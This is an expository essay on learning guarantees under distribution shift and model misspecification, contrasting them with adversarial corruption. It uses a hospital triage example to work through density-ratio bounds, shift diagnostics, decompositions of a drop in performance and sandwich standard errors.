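# Learning guarantees under distribution shift and model misspecification without an adversary

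## How shift and misspecification differ from adversarial corruption

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to one set of examples will perform on new ones. Its best-known guarantees assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and many also assume that the candidate models include a correct one. Both assumptions often fail without any attacker. If a hospital takes over a neighbouring district and its patients are suddenly older, that is distribution shift. A bank's credit risk formula that was too simple from the start is an example of model misspecification.

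A separate body of theory deals with data that somebody has tampered with. It shares much of its vocabulary with the theory of shift, including the word "adversarial", and people use bounds from one in the other. Sometimes this is legitimate, but often the resulting bound is several times too large to be useful, and occasionally it does not apply at all.

### The standard setting

Take a classifier that sorts arriving patients into urgent and not urgent. An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x holds the patient's age, pulse and so on, and the label y is the right answer. Training examples come from a probability distribution P, the training distribution. The patients whom the classifier meets in use come from the deployment distribution Q. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores each prediction of a model f, and the risk of f is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

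R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ].

Classification usually uses 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the error rate. Whoever deploys the classifier cares about R_Q(f).

The learning algorithm picks f from a hypothesis class H, for instance all linear scoring rules, or all settings of the weights in a given neural network. Nobody knows P itself, so the standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

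f̂ = argmin over f in H of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

That average estimates R_P(f) properly if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from P and none influences another.

The classical guarantee for this setting is Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of 1984. As Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε, and must manage this whatever the distribution of the inputs. In exchange it gets a promise that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class. When H contains such a perfect rule, so that some f in H has R_P(f) = 0, the problem is realizable. Agnostic learning drops the promise and asks only for a result nearly as good as the best model in the class:

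R_P(f̂) ≤ OPT + ε, where OPT = inf over f in H of R_P(f).

Both versions evaluate the model on the same distribution it was trained on. Servedio defends this with the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah, knowledge that may be worthless in a rain forest. The defense is reasonable, but people also use models on distributions that differ from the training distribution, and they want to know how well the models will perform there.

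### Departures with nobody behind them

Distribution shift means that P and Q differ as joint distributions of x and y. A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and each common kind of shift changes one factor.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, the hospital starts serving an older district, but a patient with given signs is as likely to be urgent as before. Covariate shift also goes by other names. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts shifts by their causes, calls it individual selection bias. Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, as when an epidemic increases the number of urgent cases but they look just like last year's. Under conditional shift, P(y|x) itself changes. The hospital might redefine "urgent", or a new drug might make a once alarming set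 of symptoms routine.

These kinds of shift overlap. If urgent cases become more common, then by Bayes' rule the same symptoms are more likely to come from an urgent case, so a label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well. Label shift is then a very restricted kind of conditional shift, and the restriction makes it tractable.

The class H is misspecified when it lacks the ideal rule for predicting the label from the input. This can happen even when P and Q are identical. A positive OPT does not prove misspecification, because even the ideal rule makes mistakes when patients with identical records have different outcomes.

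Misspecification is closely connected to shift, because when the model class is wrong, the best model in it depends partly on where the inputs lie. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, base a definition on this: a fitted quantity is well specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. For example, the best least-squares line for y = x² has slope 1 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though the relation between x and y is the same. Buja and colleagues also warn that robustness to changes in the input distribution is different from robustness to outliers, which is where the theory of corruption began.

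### Corruption

In Peter Huber's classic 1964 model of corruption, the training data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εG instead of P, where G is any distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary can add bad points but cannot choose which good ones are removed.

In Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, each time the learner requests an example, an adversary can, with probability η, replace it with any pair (x, y). A stronger variant, nasty noise, lets the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt.

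In worst-case perturbation of test inputs, an adversary leaves the training data unchanged but may replace each input x at deployment with any x′ in a small set B(x) of permitted changes. The risk becomes E_P[ max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]. This adversary may alter every input slightly, whereas malicious noise corrupts a few training examples arbitrarily. Hostile prompts pose a looser version of the problem for language models. *Learning Theory*, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a worst-case prompt, a shifted input distribution and a misspecified reward signal as separate ways for learning to fail.

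A malicious opponent who controls a share η of the examples can force an error of η/(1 − η) on any deterministic rule. Suppose one type of patient makes up a share ε of arrivals, and the learner can find the right label for that type only from data. If the right label is "urgent", honest examples of the type arrive at rate (1 − η)ε. The opponent uses all of its examples to show the same patient marked "not urgent". Once η = (1 − η)ε, the two labels appear equally often, and the data would look the same if the right label were "not urgent", so no algorithm can tell which is right, however much data it has. Solving for ε gives the error of η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% with 10% noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states this as the best error that deterministic rules can achieve. Tossing a coin for the disputed patients halves the expected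 error, which is why the limit in Servedio is more lenient by a factor of two. For nasty noise, the corresponding minimum error is 2η, or 20%.

Suppose instead that there is no adversary and each label flips at random with probability η = 10%. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms can then be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy, at any noise rate bounded away from one half. The lower bound on the error therefore drops from 11.1% to zero, even though the share of wrong labels is the same.

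Corruption of training data also differs from shift in its timing, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. A contaminator acts before the statistician does, and the finished model is then applied to the clean distribution, so the statistician can try to undo the damage, for example by discarding suspicious points. With shift, the training data are uncorrupted and the distribution changes after the statistician's decision, so there is nothing to clean. Discarding unusual examples may be the worst response, because patients of a kind that is rare in training may be common in deployment.

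Still, the mathematics of the two subjects overlaps. Servedio points out that agnostic learning is equivalent to learning with adversarial noise on a share OPT of the labels, even though the "noise" may only reflect a class that is too simple. In the strong contamination model, an adversary inspects the sample and alters a fixed share of it. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, a 2024 survey, notes that this model also covers samples from any distribution close enough to the assumed one, and so can express misspecification. A theorem about corruption can therefore also apply to failures that involve no adversary.

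### Two senses of "adversarial"

In everyday use, "adversary" implies an opponent who reacts, such as a spammer who rewrites messages until they pass the filter. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) defines the formal version, an adaptive adversary, as one who chooses each part of the input as a function of the algorithm's earlier decisions. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) contrasts an adaptive contaminator, who sees the sample before altering it, with a weaker, oblivious one, who must commit to a plan before seeing the sample.

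Theorists also call a theorem "adversarial" if it holds for every distribution in some set, even when there is no opponent. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) use "adversarial covariate shift" to mean that the distribution of inputs changes arbitrarily while the quantity to predict stays fixed, as could happen when a population ages. PAC learning is also adversarial in this sense, because it must succeed for every input distribution. So is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst distribution in a chosen set.

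The way to tell which sense a theorem supports is to look at the order of its quantifiers. Compare two statements about a trained model f̂ and a bound b:

- For every Q in the set, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, R_Q(f̂) ≤ b.
- With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, R_Q(f̂) ≤ b for every Q in the set at once.

A guarantee can hold with high probability for each distribution Q separately, or with high probability for every Q in a set at once. In the first case, each Q has its own small collection of unlucky samples on which the bound fails, so an opponent who has seen the model can look for a Q for which the observed sample was unlucky. Only the second kind of guarantee covers that opponent, and only while the opponent chooses Q from the set. For example, a test on 1,000 patients from a new hospital provides a good deal of information about how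 a classifier performs there, but much less if someone chose the hospital after the test because the classifier does badly there.

When no opponent reacts, the weaker ordering is often enough. Worst-case theorems are still useful because it is sensible to want a guarantee for every distribution in a set when nobody knows which one will occur.

### Guarantees between i.i.d. and the worst case

Computer scientists first faced the question of how large a set of inputs a guarantee should cover when they studied running times. The simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice but needs exponential time on contrived inputs, so judging it by its worst case would mean rejecting a method that has worked for decades. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose the input and then perturb it slightly at random, which is usually enough to remove the contrived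 structure. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) describes a wider family of these hybrids, called semi-random models, in which a random process and an adversary together produce the input.

In learning, a beyond-worst-case guarantee holds under a stated restriction on the data that is weaker than i.i.d. sampling but more favourable to the learner than an unrestricted adversary. One example is a cap on how far the inputs may shift, and a similar cap makes it possible to learn from sequences in which each new input may follow a different distribution. Such guarantees can be tighter because a bound over a set of distributions has to cover the worst one. Removing distributions that cannot occur never loosens the bound and may tighten it a great deal. In return, the user has to assume that the data satisfy the restriction, and the bound is not guaranteed if they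 don't.

### The triage example

Suppose the patients fall into two groups, A and B, and each patient's record shows their group. The triage classifier errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B. Training patients were 80% A and 20% B, and deployment patients are 30% A and 70% B. The mix of patients within each group and their right answers have not changed, so each group's error rate stays the same in deployment.

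Training error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. Deployment error is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%. The overall error rate nearly doubles because the mix of inputs changes, even though the classifier's error rate on each kind of input stays the same.

Now suppose an analyst knows the 8% but not where the mistakes fall. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) measures how many times more likely an input is under Q than under P. Here it is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for group A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for group B, so its largest value, C, is 3.5. Write e(x) for the expected loss of f at input x, which covariate shift leaves alone. Then

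R_Q(f) = ∫ e(x) q(x) dx = ∫ e(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx ≤ C · R_P(f).

The bound is 3.5 × 8% = 28%. In *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) use this inequality to show that an efficiently learnable class stays efficiently learnable under covariate shift, with the number of training examples growing polynomially in C. The learner aims for a training error C times smaller than the desired deployment error. To guarantee 8% in deployment, the hospital would need about 2.3% in training.

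The bound of 28% is the tightest possible given what the analyst knows, even though the true error is 15.5%. A classifier that makes no errors on group A and errs on 40% of group B also has 8% training error, and its deployment error is 28%. One that errs on 10% of A and none of B has the same training error, but its deployment error is only 3%. The bound is loose because the analyst doesn't know which of these classifiers they have.

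Treating the shift as corruption discards more information. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here that event is "the patient is in group B", and the distance is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. "The classifier is wrong" is also an event, so its probability can rise by at most 0.5, and the bound is 8% + 50% = 58%. An adversary allowed to move half of the total probability could reach this bound by moving it from patients the classifier gets right to patients it gets wrong. Misclassified patients would then be 7.25 times as common as before, which exceeds the cap of 3.5. The real shift also moved half the probability, but from a group with 5% error to a group with 20%, so the error rose by 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 percentage points.

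Total variation can also give the better bound. If 1% of deployment patients are of a kind that never appeared in training and the rest are as before, C is infinite and the density-ratio bound is useless, while total variation gives a useful bound of 9%. When both bounds can be computed, the smaller one is more informative.

The density-ratio bound requires two conditions, and covariate shift guarantees only one of them. The other is that C is finite. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which the training inputs are the odd multiples of a small step along a line, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even multiples, all labelled 1. No input occurs in both sets, so the labelling is consistent and covariate shift formally holds. But C is infinite, and a classifier can be perfect in training and wrong on every deployment input.

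The other condition is that P(y|x) stays fixed. Suppose that, besides the change in its patients, the hospital revises its rules so that the right answer flips for 10% of group B. Deployment error can then reach 15.5% + 0.7 × 10% = 22.5%. Bounds that allow for a change in P(y|x) include a separate term for it. For example, the bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) has one term for the distance between the input distributions and another for the average change in the labelling rule. The hospital could not estimate the second term from its new patients' records alone, because revising the rules does not change x.

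## Finding out which kind of change has occurred

The triage example assumed staff knew that only the hospital's mix of patients had changed. At a real hospital, staff would notice older patients or more mistakes and have to work out the cause before relying on the density-ratio bound.

It makes sense to test the inputs first, then the label frequencies, then the label given the input, because only the first test works without labels from deployment.

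### Testing the inputs

In a two-sample test, an analyst measures the difference between a sample from P and a sample from Q, then calculates how often a difference at least that large would occur if P and Q were the same. That frequency is the p-value, and a value below 5% usually counts as evidence of a shift.

The simplest tests compare one feature at a time, so they can miss changes in the correlation between features. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) simulated two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. Even with 50,000 samples from each distribution, the feature-by-feature tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The missed change was relevant because the label depended on the product of the two features.

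A classifier two-sample test can detect such combinations. The analyst pools equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, trains a domain classifier to predict which source each input came from, and measures its accuracy on inputs held back from its training. If the inputs have not changed, the expected accuracy is 50%. The test's chance of detecting a real change (its power) grows with the accuracy above 50% and with the number of held-back inputs. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) points out that holding back more inputs leaves fewer for training the classifier, which tends to lower its accuracy.

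In the triage example, the best rule is to guess "training" for group A and "deployment" for group B. It is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75% of the time, and 30 held-back patients are enough to distinguish that from 50% about nine times in ten. If the best achievable accuracy were 55%, the same reliability would take about 850 patients. The amount of data needed varies similarly in published tests. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022), a test on raw inputs detected strong added noise 67% of the time with 100 deployment inputs and every time with 1,000. It detected weak noise 40% of the time with 100 inputs, 63% with 1,000 and 80% with 10,000.

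Researchers disagree about which test is best. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton detected shifts best by running ordinary two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier. They found domain classifiers more helpful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful. But in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), a domain classifier trained on only 1% of the original data detected a change in the quality of retinal images 72% of the time from 100 images, while two other tests detected it 14% and 3% of the time. A domain classifier is a reasonable default, partly because the later steps need one.

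### Testing the labels

Testing whether the label frequencies have changed only requires counting the labels in a sample of deployment patients. Suppose 20% of training patients were urgent and the share has risen to 30%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 140 labelled patients give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise to 22% with the same probability would take about 3,200. Without labels, the classifier's predictions can still be used to estimate the new frequencies, but only on the assumption that P(x|y) is unchanged.

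We cannot tell why the label frequencies P(y) changed from the change alone. P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the inputs, so it can change because the input distribution P(x) changed, because P(y|x) changed, or both.

The remaining test, of the label given the input, is the hard one. It is tempting to run a two-sample test on whole examples (x, y), but *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) warns that such a test may reject merely because the inputs differ. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, get round this by subtraction. They measure shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over deployment data, of the logarithm of the density ratio. It splits exactly:

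KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x).

A domain classifier that uses both x and y gives an estimate of the left-hand side, and one that uses only x gives an estimate of KL(x). The difference is the part due to the changed relation between x and y. To compute a p-value for it, Maia Polo and colleagues fit a model of y given x and repeatedly replace the real deployment labels with random draws from that model. If the real labels nearly always give a larger divergence than the random ones, they conclude that the relation has changed. The false-alarm rate can exceed its nominal level by as much as the distance between the fitted model and the true distribution of y given x.

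Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that, for continuous inputs, a test that controls its false alarms for every distribution has no power against any alternative. No two patients have exactly the same age, pulse and temperature, so the data never contain a training label and a deployment label for the same input, and any apparent change could come from a single relation between input and label that varies sharply between neighbouring inputs. An analyst has to rule this out by assuming, for instance, that the relation is smooth.

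The difficulty disappears when there are only two groups of patients. If the hospital knows that group B's error rate was 20% in training, it needs about 140 labelled group B patients to detect a rise to 30%, by the same calculation as before. Since 70% of deployment patients are in group B, the hospital would have to label about 200 patients chosen at random. The deployment sample can be much smaller than the training sample, as *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) notes, but the hospital still needs one. An analyst needs this step even when the first two tests find no change, because the relation between inputs and labels can change while the distribution of each stays the same. Mougan and colleagues also built a case where this happens, in which the two features swap roles in producing the label.

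### Splitting a fall in performance

A test can show that something changed, but the hospital also wants to know how much each change cost. Write e_P(x) for the classifier's expected loss at input x if labels follow the training relation, and e_Q(x) for its expected loss if they follow the deployment relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, choose a third distribution of inputs, S, which covers only inputs that occur under both P and Q, and move from P to Q through it:

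R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_S[e_P] − E_P[e_P]) + E_S[e_Q − e_P] + (E_Q[e_Q] − E_S[e_Q]).

The first term is large if the inputs common to both distributions were the hard ones in training. The middle term is the added error from the changed relation between inputs and labels, with the input distribution held fixed at S. The last term is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

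Going through S is necessary because e_P(x) is the average loss on training patients with input x, and it is undefined where there are no such patients. More training data would not help. Chen and Xia (2026) explain in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that probability theory determines P(y|x) only on inputs that can occur under P. Elsewhere P(y|x) can be given any value, so the average of e_P over Q could be almost anything.

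Cai and colleagues make the density of S proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high where both densities are high. They estimate averages over S by weighting each training example by the domain classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment example by the probability that it came from training. No weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual examples can't dominate the estimate.

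In the triage example, the shared mix S is 58% group A and 42% group B. The classifier's error is 8% on the training mix, 11.2% on S and 15.5% on the deployment mix. The two input terms are therefore 3.2 and 4.3 percentage points, and the middle term is zero, as expected.

Now suppose group B's error also rises, from 20% to 30%. Deployment error becomes 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%, which is 14.5 points above training error. How much of this is due to the changed relation depends on the mix of patients on which the analyst compares the old and new error rates:

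| Mix used for the comparison | Due to changed inputs | Due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix (20% group B) | 12.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Shared mix (42% group B) | 10.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Deployment mix (70% group B) | 7.5 points | 7.0 points |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. If the hospital wants to know how much it would gain by getting group B's error back down to 20%, the deployment mix is the one to use, and it gives 7 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the average loss this way, then searches for the subgroups where performance fell most. But the deployment mix requires e_P at every deployment input, so the shared mix is the fallback when some of those inputs never occurred in training. An analyst could report from the middle row that the fall is "mostly due to changed inputs", but in the last row the two contributions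 are nearly equal.

Chen and Xia define conditional shift without requiring overlap. They pair training inputs with nearby deployment inputs, choosing the pairing that minimizes how far probability moves plus a small penalty that makes the pairing unique, and compare the label distributions within each pair. Under this definition, the earlier example of odd and even multiples counts as a large conditional shift, as most people would probably want. However, a fixed relation between inputs and labels can also count as a shift, because labels may differ between paired inputs that are some distance apart.

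The split is useful because different kinds of change need different remedies. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from census data in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented. Most of the fall in accuracy came from changed inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the loss came mainly from the last term, which covers unfamiliar inputs. Reweighting could not help because there were no older people in the data to give more weight, but adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

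### Which changes happen in practice

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data (records with named columns). In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models on census, taxi and traffic-accident data from one place or period and tested them on another. They found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and used the method of Cai and colleagues to split each fall by kind of shift. In the introduction, they attribute 80% of these falls mainly to conditional shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. In the body of the paper, they report that it accounts for over half of the fall in 87% of cases. In their August 2025 revision, which uses eight datasets and 172 pairs, they still find conditional shift the most common kind.

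Either way, this is a large majority, but only of the 169 pairs with large falls. The exact percentages also depend on the choice of mix. In the triage example, changing the mix moved the relation's share of the damage from 14% to 48%.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, ran 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. The baseline models' accuracy was between 1 and 34 points lower after the shift. The size of the gap correlated with the change in label frequencies, at about 0.7, and had no clear relation to their measures of changed inputs or of a changed relation between inputs and labels. This correlation does not establish that label shift caused the falls, because they use that term for any change in P(y), which can also result from changed inputs or a changed relation.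 They also chose only tasks that had a gap, and 15 tasks are few for a correlation. The pair-by-pair splits are better evidence of what causes the falls.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled the largest collection of shifts. They took three census tasks (income, moving house and public health insurance), trained on each of 51 US states and territories, and tested on each of the other 50, for a total of 3 × 51 × 50 = 7,650 shifts. They too applied the split by Cai and colleagues, and ranked the pairs by the damage from the changed relation. That damage seems to be concentrated in a minority of pairs. On the insurance task, adapting the model with 32 labelled deployment examples gained an average of 5.4 points in the worst 500 pairs and 1.2 points over all 2,550, so the other 2,050 pairs must have gained only about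 0.2 points on average. The 7,650 shifts are far from independent, because they reuse the same 51 populations and survey.

Since then, researchers have produced more diagnostic tools than new counts. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) identifies the features whose relation to the label has changed, but it relies on Wang and colleagues for the claim that such changes do the most damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies eight business-data tasks, four as mainly covariate shift and four as covariate shift plus a changed relation between features and label. The classification is rough, because the paper infers the changed relation partly from the change in accuracy, and accuracy rose in six of the eight tasks, by 63 points in one.

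Conditional shift is probably the main cause of large failures on census-like records, but there is much less evidence about other kinds of data. Zeng and colleagues expect changed inputs to be the main cause for images, because people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from.

### Hidden causes

Conditional shift may be so common in tabular data because tables leave things out. Suppose an unrecorded variable u affects both the inputs and the label. Then

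P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, u) P(u|x), summed over the values of u.

If u becomes more common, P(u|x) generally changes, and P(y|x) changes with it, even though patients with a given x and u are as likely to be urgent as before. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that this hidden confounding is the normal case, and that a single change in u can simultaneously shift the inputs, the labels and the relation between them. In one of the paper's simulations, y rises with x within every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data learns that y falls as x rises.

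The variant of the triage example could have arisen this way, without a new definition of "urgent" or a drug that changed what the symptoms mean. Suppose some patients in group B have a heart condition that the record omits, and the classifier errs on 60% of them and on 10% of the rest of the group. If these patients make up 20% of group B in training and 40% in deployment, the group's error rises from 20% to 30%.

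If the hospital had recorded the condition, the same event would have been covariate shift. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving education out of the employment data. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and the split attributed much of the loss to a changed relation. When they put education back and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Wang and colleagues had to guess which variable was missing. An income model from California had failed in Puerto Rico, and they guessed that English proficiency might explain why. Adding it reduced the drop in performance from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference when they moved the California model to South Dakota.

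Finding a change in the inputs does not by itself justify assuming covariate shift. Whatever brought in the new patients may also have changed something that is not in their records, and no test on the inputs can rule this out. Recording more variables makes the assumption more plausible, but it also reduces the overlap. Patients in group B with the heart condition are 4% of training patients and 28% of deployment patients, so recording the condition raises C from 3.5 to 7 and the density-ratio bound from 28% to 56%. The new bound is valid, whereas the old one was not guaranteed to hold once the unrecorded condition had become more common.

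### Telling a wrong model from a changed relation

Misspecification can look like conditional shift. The first check is to compute the residuals, the differences between the labels and the model's predictions, on training data held out from fitting. If the model is right, they average zero at every input. For example, the best straight-line fit to y = x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, is y = x − 1/6. Its residuals are about +0.17 at both ends and −0.08 in the middle. A pattern like this on data from P cannot be due to shift. It can be due to too little training data or a fitting procedure that constrains the model too much, so the analyst should also check whether it persists with a larger sample. For the triage classifier, the equivalent is to compare predicted and actual rates of urgent cases in each age band.

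The second check is to refit the model on subsets of the data. The line has slope 0.5 when fitted to the lower half of the training inputs and 1.5 when fitted to the upper half. A correct model would give roughly the same estimates on both halves, which follows from Buja and colleagues' definition of a well-specified model.

Now let the deployment inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5. A line fitted there has slope 2, compared with 1 in training, which could mislead an analyst into concluding that the relation has changed. Refitting both lines on the inputs that the two samples share, between 0.5 and 1, gives a slope of 1.5 in each. If the relation had changed there, the fits would generally differ. In practice the shared inputs seldom have the same distribution in both samples, so the analyst has to reweight them before refitting. Wang and colleagues refit on the overlap in this way to locate where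 the relation differs between two places.

The same mistake can occur in a formal procedure. The conditional test of Maia Polo and colleagues draws its comparison labels from a fitted model, and if that model is misspecified, the real labels may look unusual even when nothing has changed. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) presents a procedure for when a lender's scoring model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model, which it interprets as a changed relation. But the remainder also includes errors in the weights and the decline on borrowers unlike any in the training data.

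Error rates by group can also mislead when the groups are coarse. If group B's new patients are older, and the classifier was always poor with the very old, the group's error will rise even though P(y|x) is unchanged. Before concluding that the relation has changed, the hospital should compare error rates within age bands of group B. If they match those in training, the group's error rose because its mix of ages changed.

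## What a model learns when no candidate is correct

Suppose there is no shift, so Q = P, and those checks on held-out training data show that the model class is wrong. More data cannot make any candidate correct, but it does make the outcome more predictable. Many fitting procedures settle on one particular wrong model as the sample grows, and an analyst can often work out which one.

### The closest wrong model

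Many models give a probability p_θ(y|x) for each possible label, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the observed labels most probable. This is also the θ with the lowest average log loss, −log p_θ(y|x). As the sample grows, that average approaches its expected value, which splits into two parts:

E_P[ −log p_θ(y|x) ] = E_P[ −log P(y|x) ] + KL(P, p_θ).

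A model's expected log loss is the entropy of y given x under P plus the KL divergence between the truth and the model, which here means the average of log[ P(y|x) / p_θ(y|x) ] over data from P. The entropy is the same for every θ, so maximum likelihood converges to the member of the class with the smallest divergence, if the closest member is unique and some regularity conditions hold. Halbert White developed this theory in 1982.

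If the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed spread around a straight line, its log loss is a constant multiple of the squared error, plus another constant, so the closest model is the least-squares line. That line is the projection of the true curve onto the set of all lines, just as the foot of a perpendicular is the nearest point on a plane. The line's residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with the input, so changing the slope or intercept cannot reduce the mean squared error.

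Take y = x² with no noise, and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. The inputs have mean 1 and variance 1/3, and their covariance with x² is 2/3, so the slope is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. The line has to pass through the point of means, (1, 4/3), which makes it y = 2x − 2/3. Its residual at x is

x² − 2x + 2/3 = (x − 1)² − 1/3,

which is +2/3 at both ends and −1/3 in the middle. The mean squared error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089, and it stays there however large the sample.

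Estimating the limiting parameter precisely is of little use to an analyst who can't say what it means. Here the fitted line has a slope of 2, but the truth is a curve whose steepness runs from 0 to 4 over these inputs. That steepness averages 2, so the slope is a reasonable summary, though a different spread of inputs would change it. The statistician David Freedman accepted the mathematics of fitting wrong models but objected to its use in practice. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) responds to this criticism by proposing a meaning for such coefficients.

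### Standard errors from the sandwich formula

The fitted slope varies from sample to sample, and the usual formula for its variance assumes that the model is right. The sandwich formula drops that assumption. Write r for the residual and m for the mean input. With n examples, the two formulas for the slope are

usual variance = E[r²] / (n · Var(x))

sandwich variance = E[(x − m)² r²] / (n · Var(x)²).

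The usual variance formula and the sandwich formula agree if the size of the residuals is unrelated to the distance from m. In the example, the largest residuals are at the ends, where a point has the most influence on the slope, so the usual formula underestimates the variance. It gives (4/15)/n, while the sandwich gives (44/105)/n, which is 57% more. With 100 examples, the standard errors are 0.052 and 0.065, and a nominal 95% confidence interval from the usual formula contains the limiting slope of 2 only about 88% of the time.

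With several parameters, the sandwich formula is A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, named for the B between two copies of A⁻¹. A is the matrix of expected second derivatives of the loss at the limiting θ, and B is the covariance matrix of its first derivatives. If the model is correct and the loss is log loss, A equals B and the formula reduces to the usual A⁻¹/n.

The example has no noise, so the slope varies only because each sample contains different inputs. Statisticians commonly treat the inputs as fixed, in which case repeating the experiment would give exactly the same line and the standard error would be zero. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it perilous to ignore the randomness of the inputs when the model is wrong. Instead of using the formula, one can resample whole (x, y) pairs from the data, refit each time and measure how much the slope varies. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that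 the sandwich is a limiting case of this procedure, but warns that it can be inefficient when the model is right.

### What the agnostic guarantee leaves open

Agnostic learning concerns the risk instead of the parameters. One version of its guarantee, the Occam's razor bound, starts with a weight w(f) for each classifier f, fixed before anyone looks at the data, with weights that add up to 1. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, state it as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f at once,

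R_P(f) ≤ (training error of f) + √[ (ln(1/w(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ].

The bound has to hold for every f at once because the algorithm chooses f after looking at the sample. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 candidate triage rules with equal weights and 10,000 labelled patients. The rule that ERM picks has a true error at most 2.3 percentage points above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most 1.4 points above that rule's true error. Together, with 95% confidence,

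R_P(f̂) ≤ OPT + 3.7 percentage points.

This argument does not require any of the rules to be correct. Four times as many patients would halve the 3.7 points but would not change OPT. For infinite classes, a measure of complexity such as the VC dimension replaces the number of rules.

The guarantee covers only the average loss, not which inputs the remaining errors fall on. With 0-1 loss, they could fall almost anywhere. In the triage example, three quite different classifiers each had 8% training error, and one made all its mistakes on group B. If 8% were the best the class could do, all three would fully meet the guarantee.

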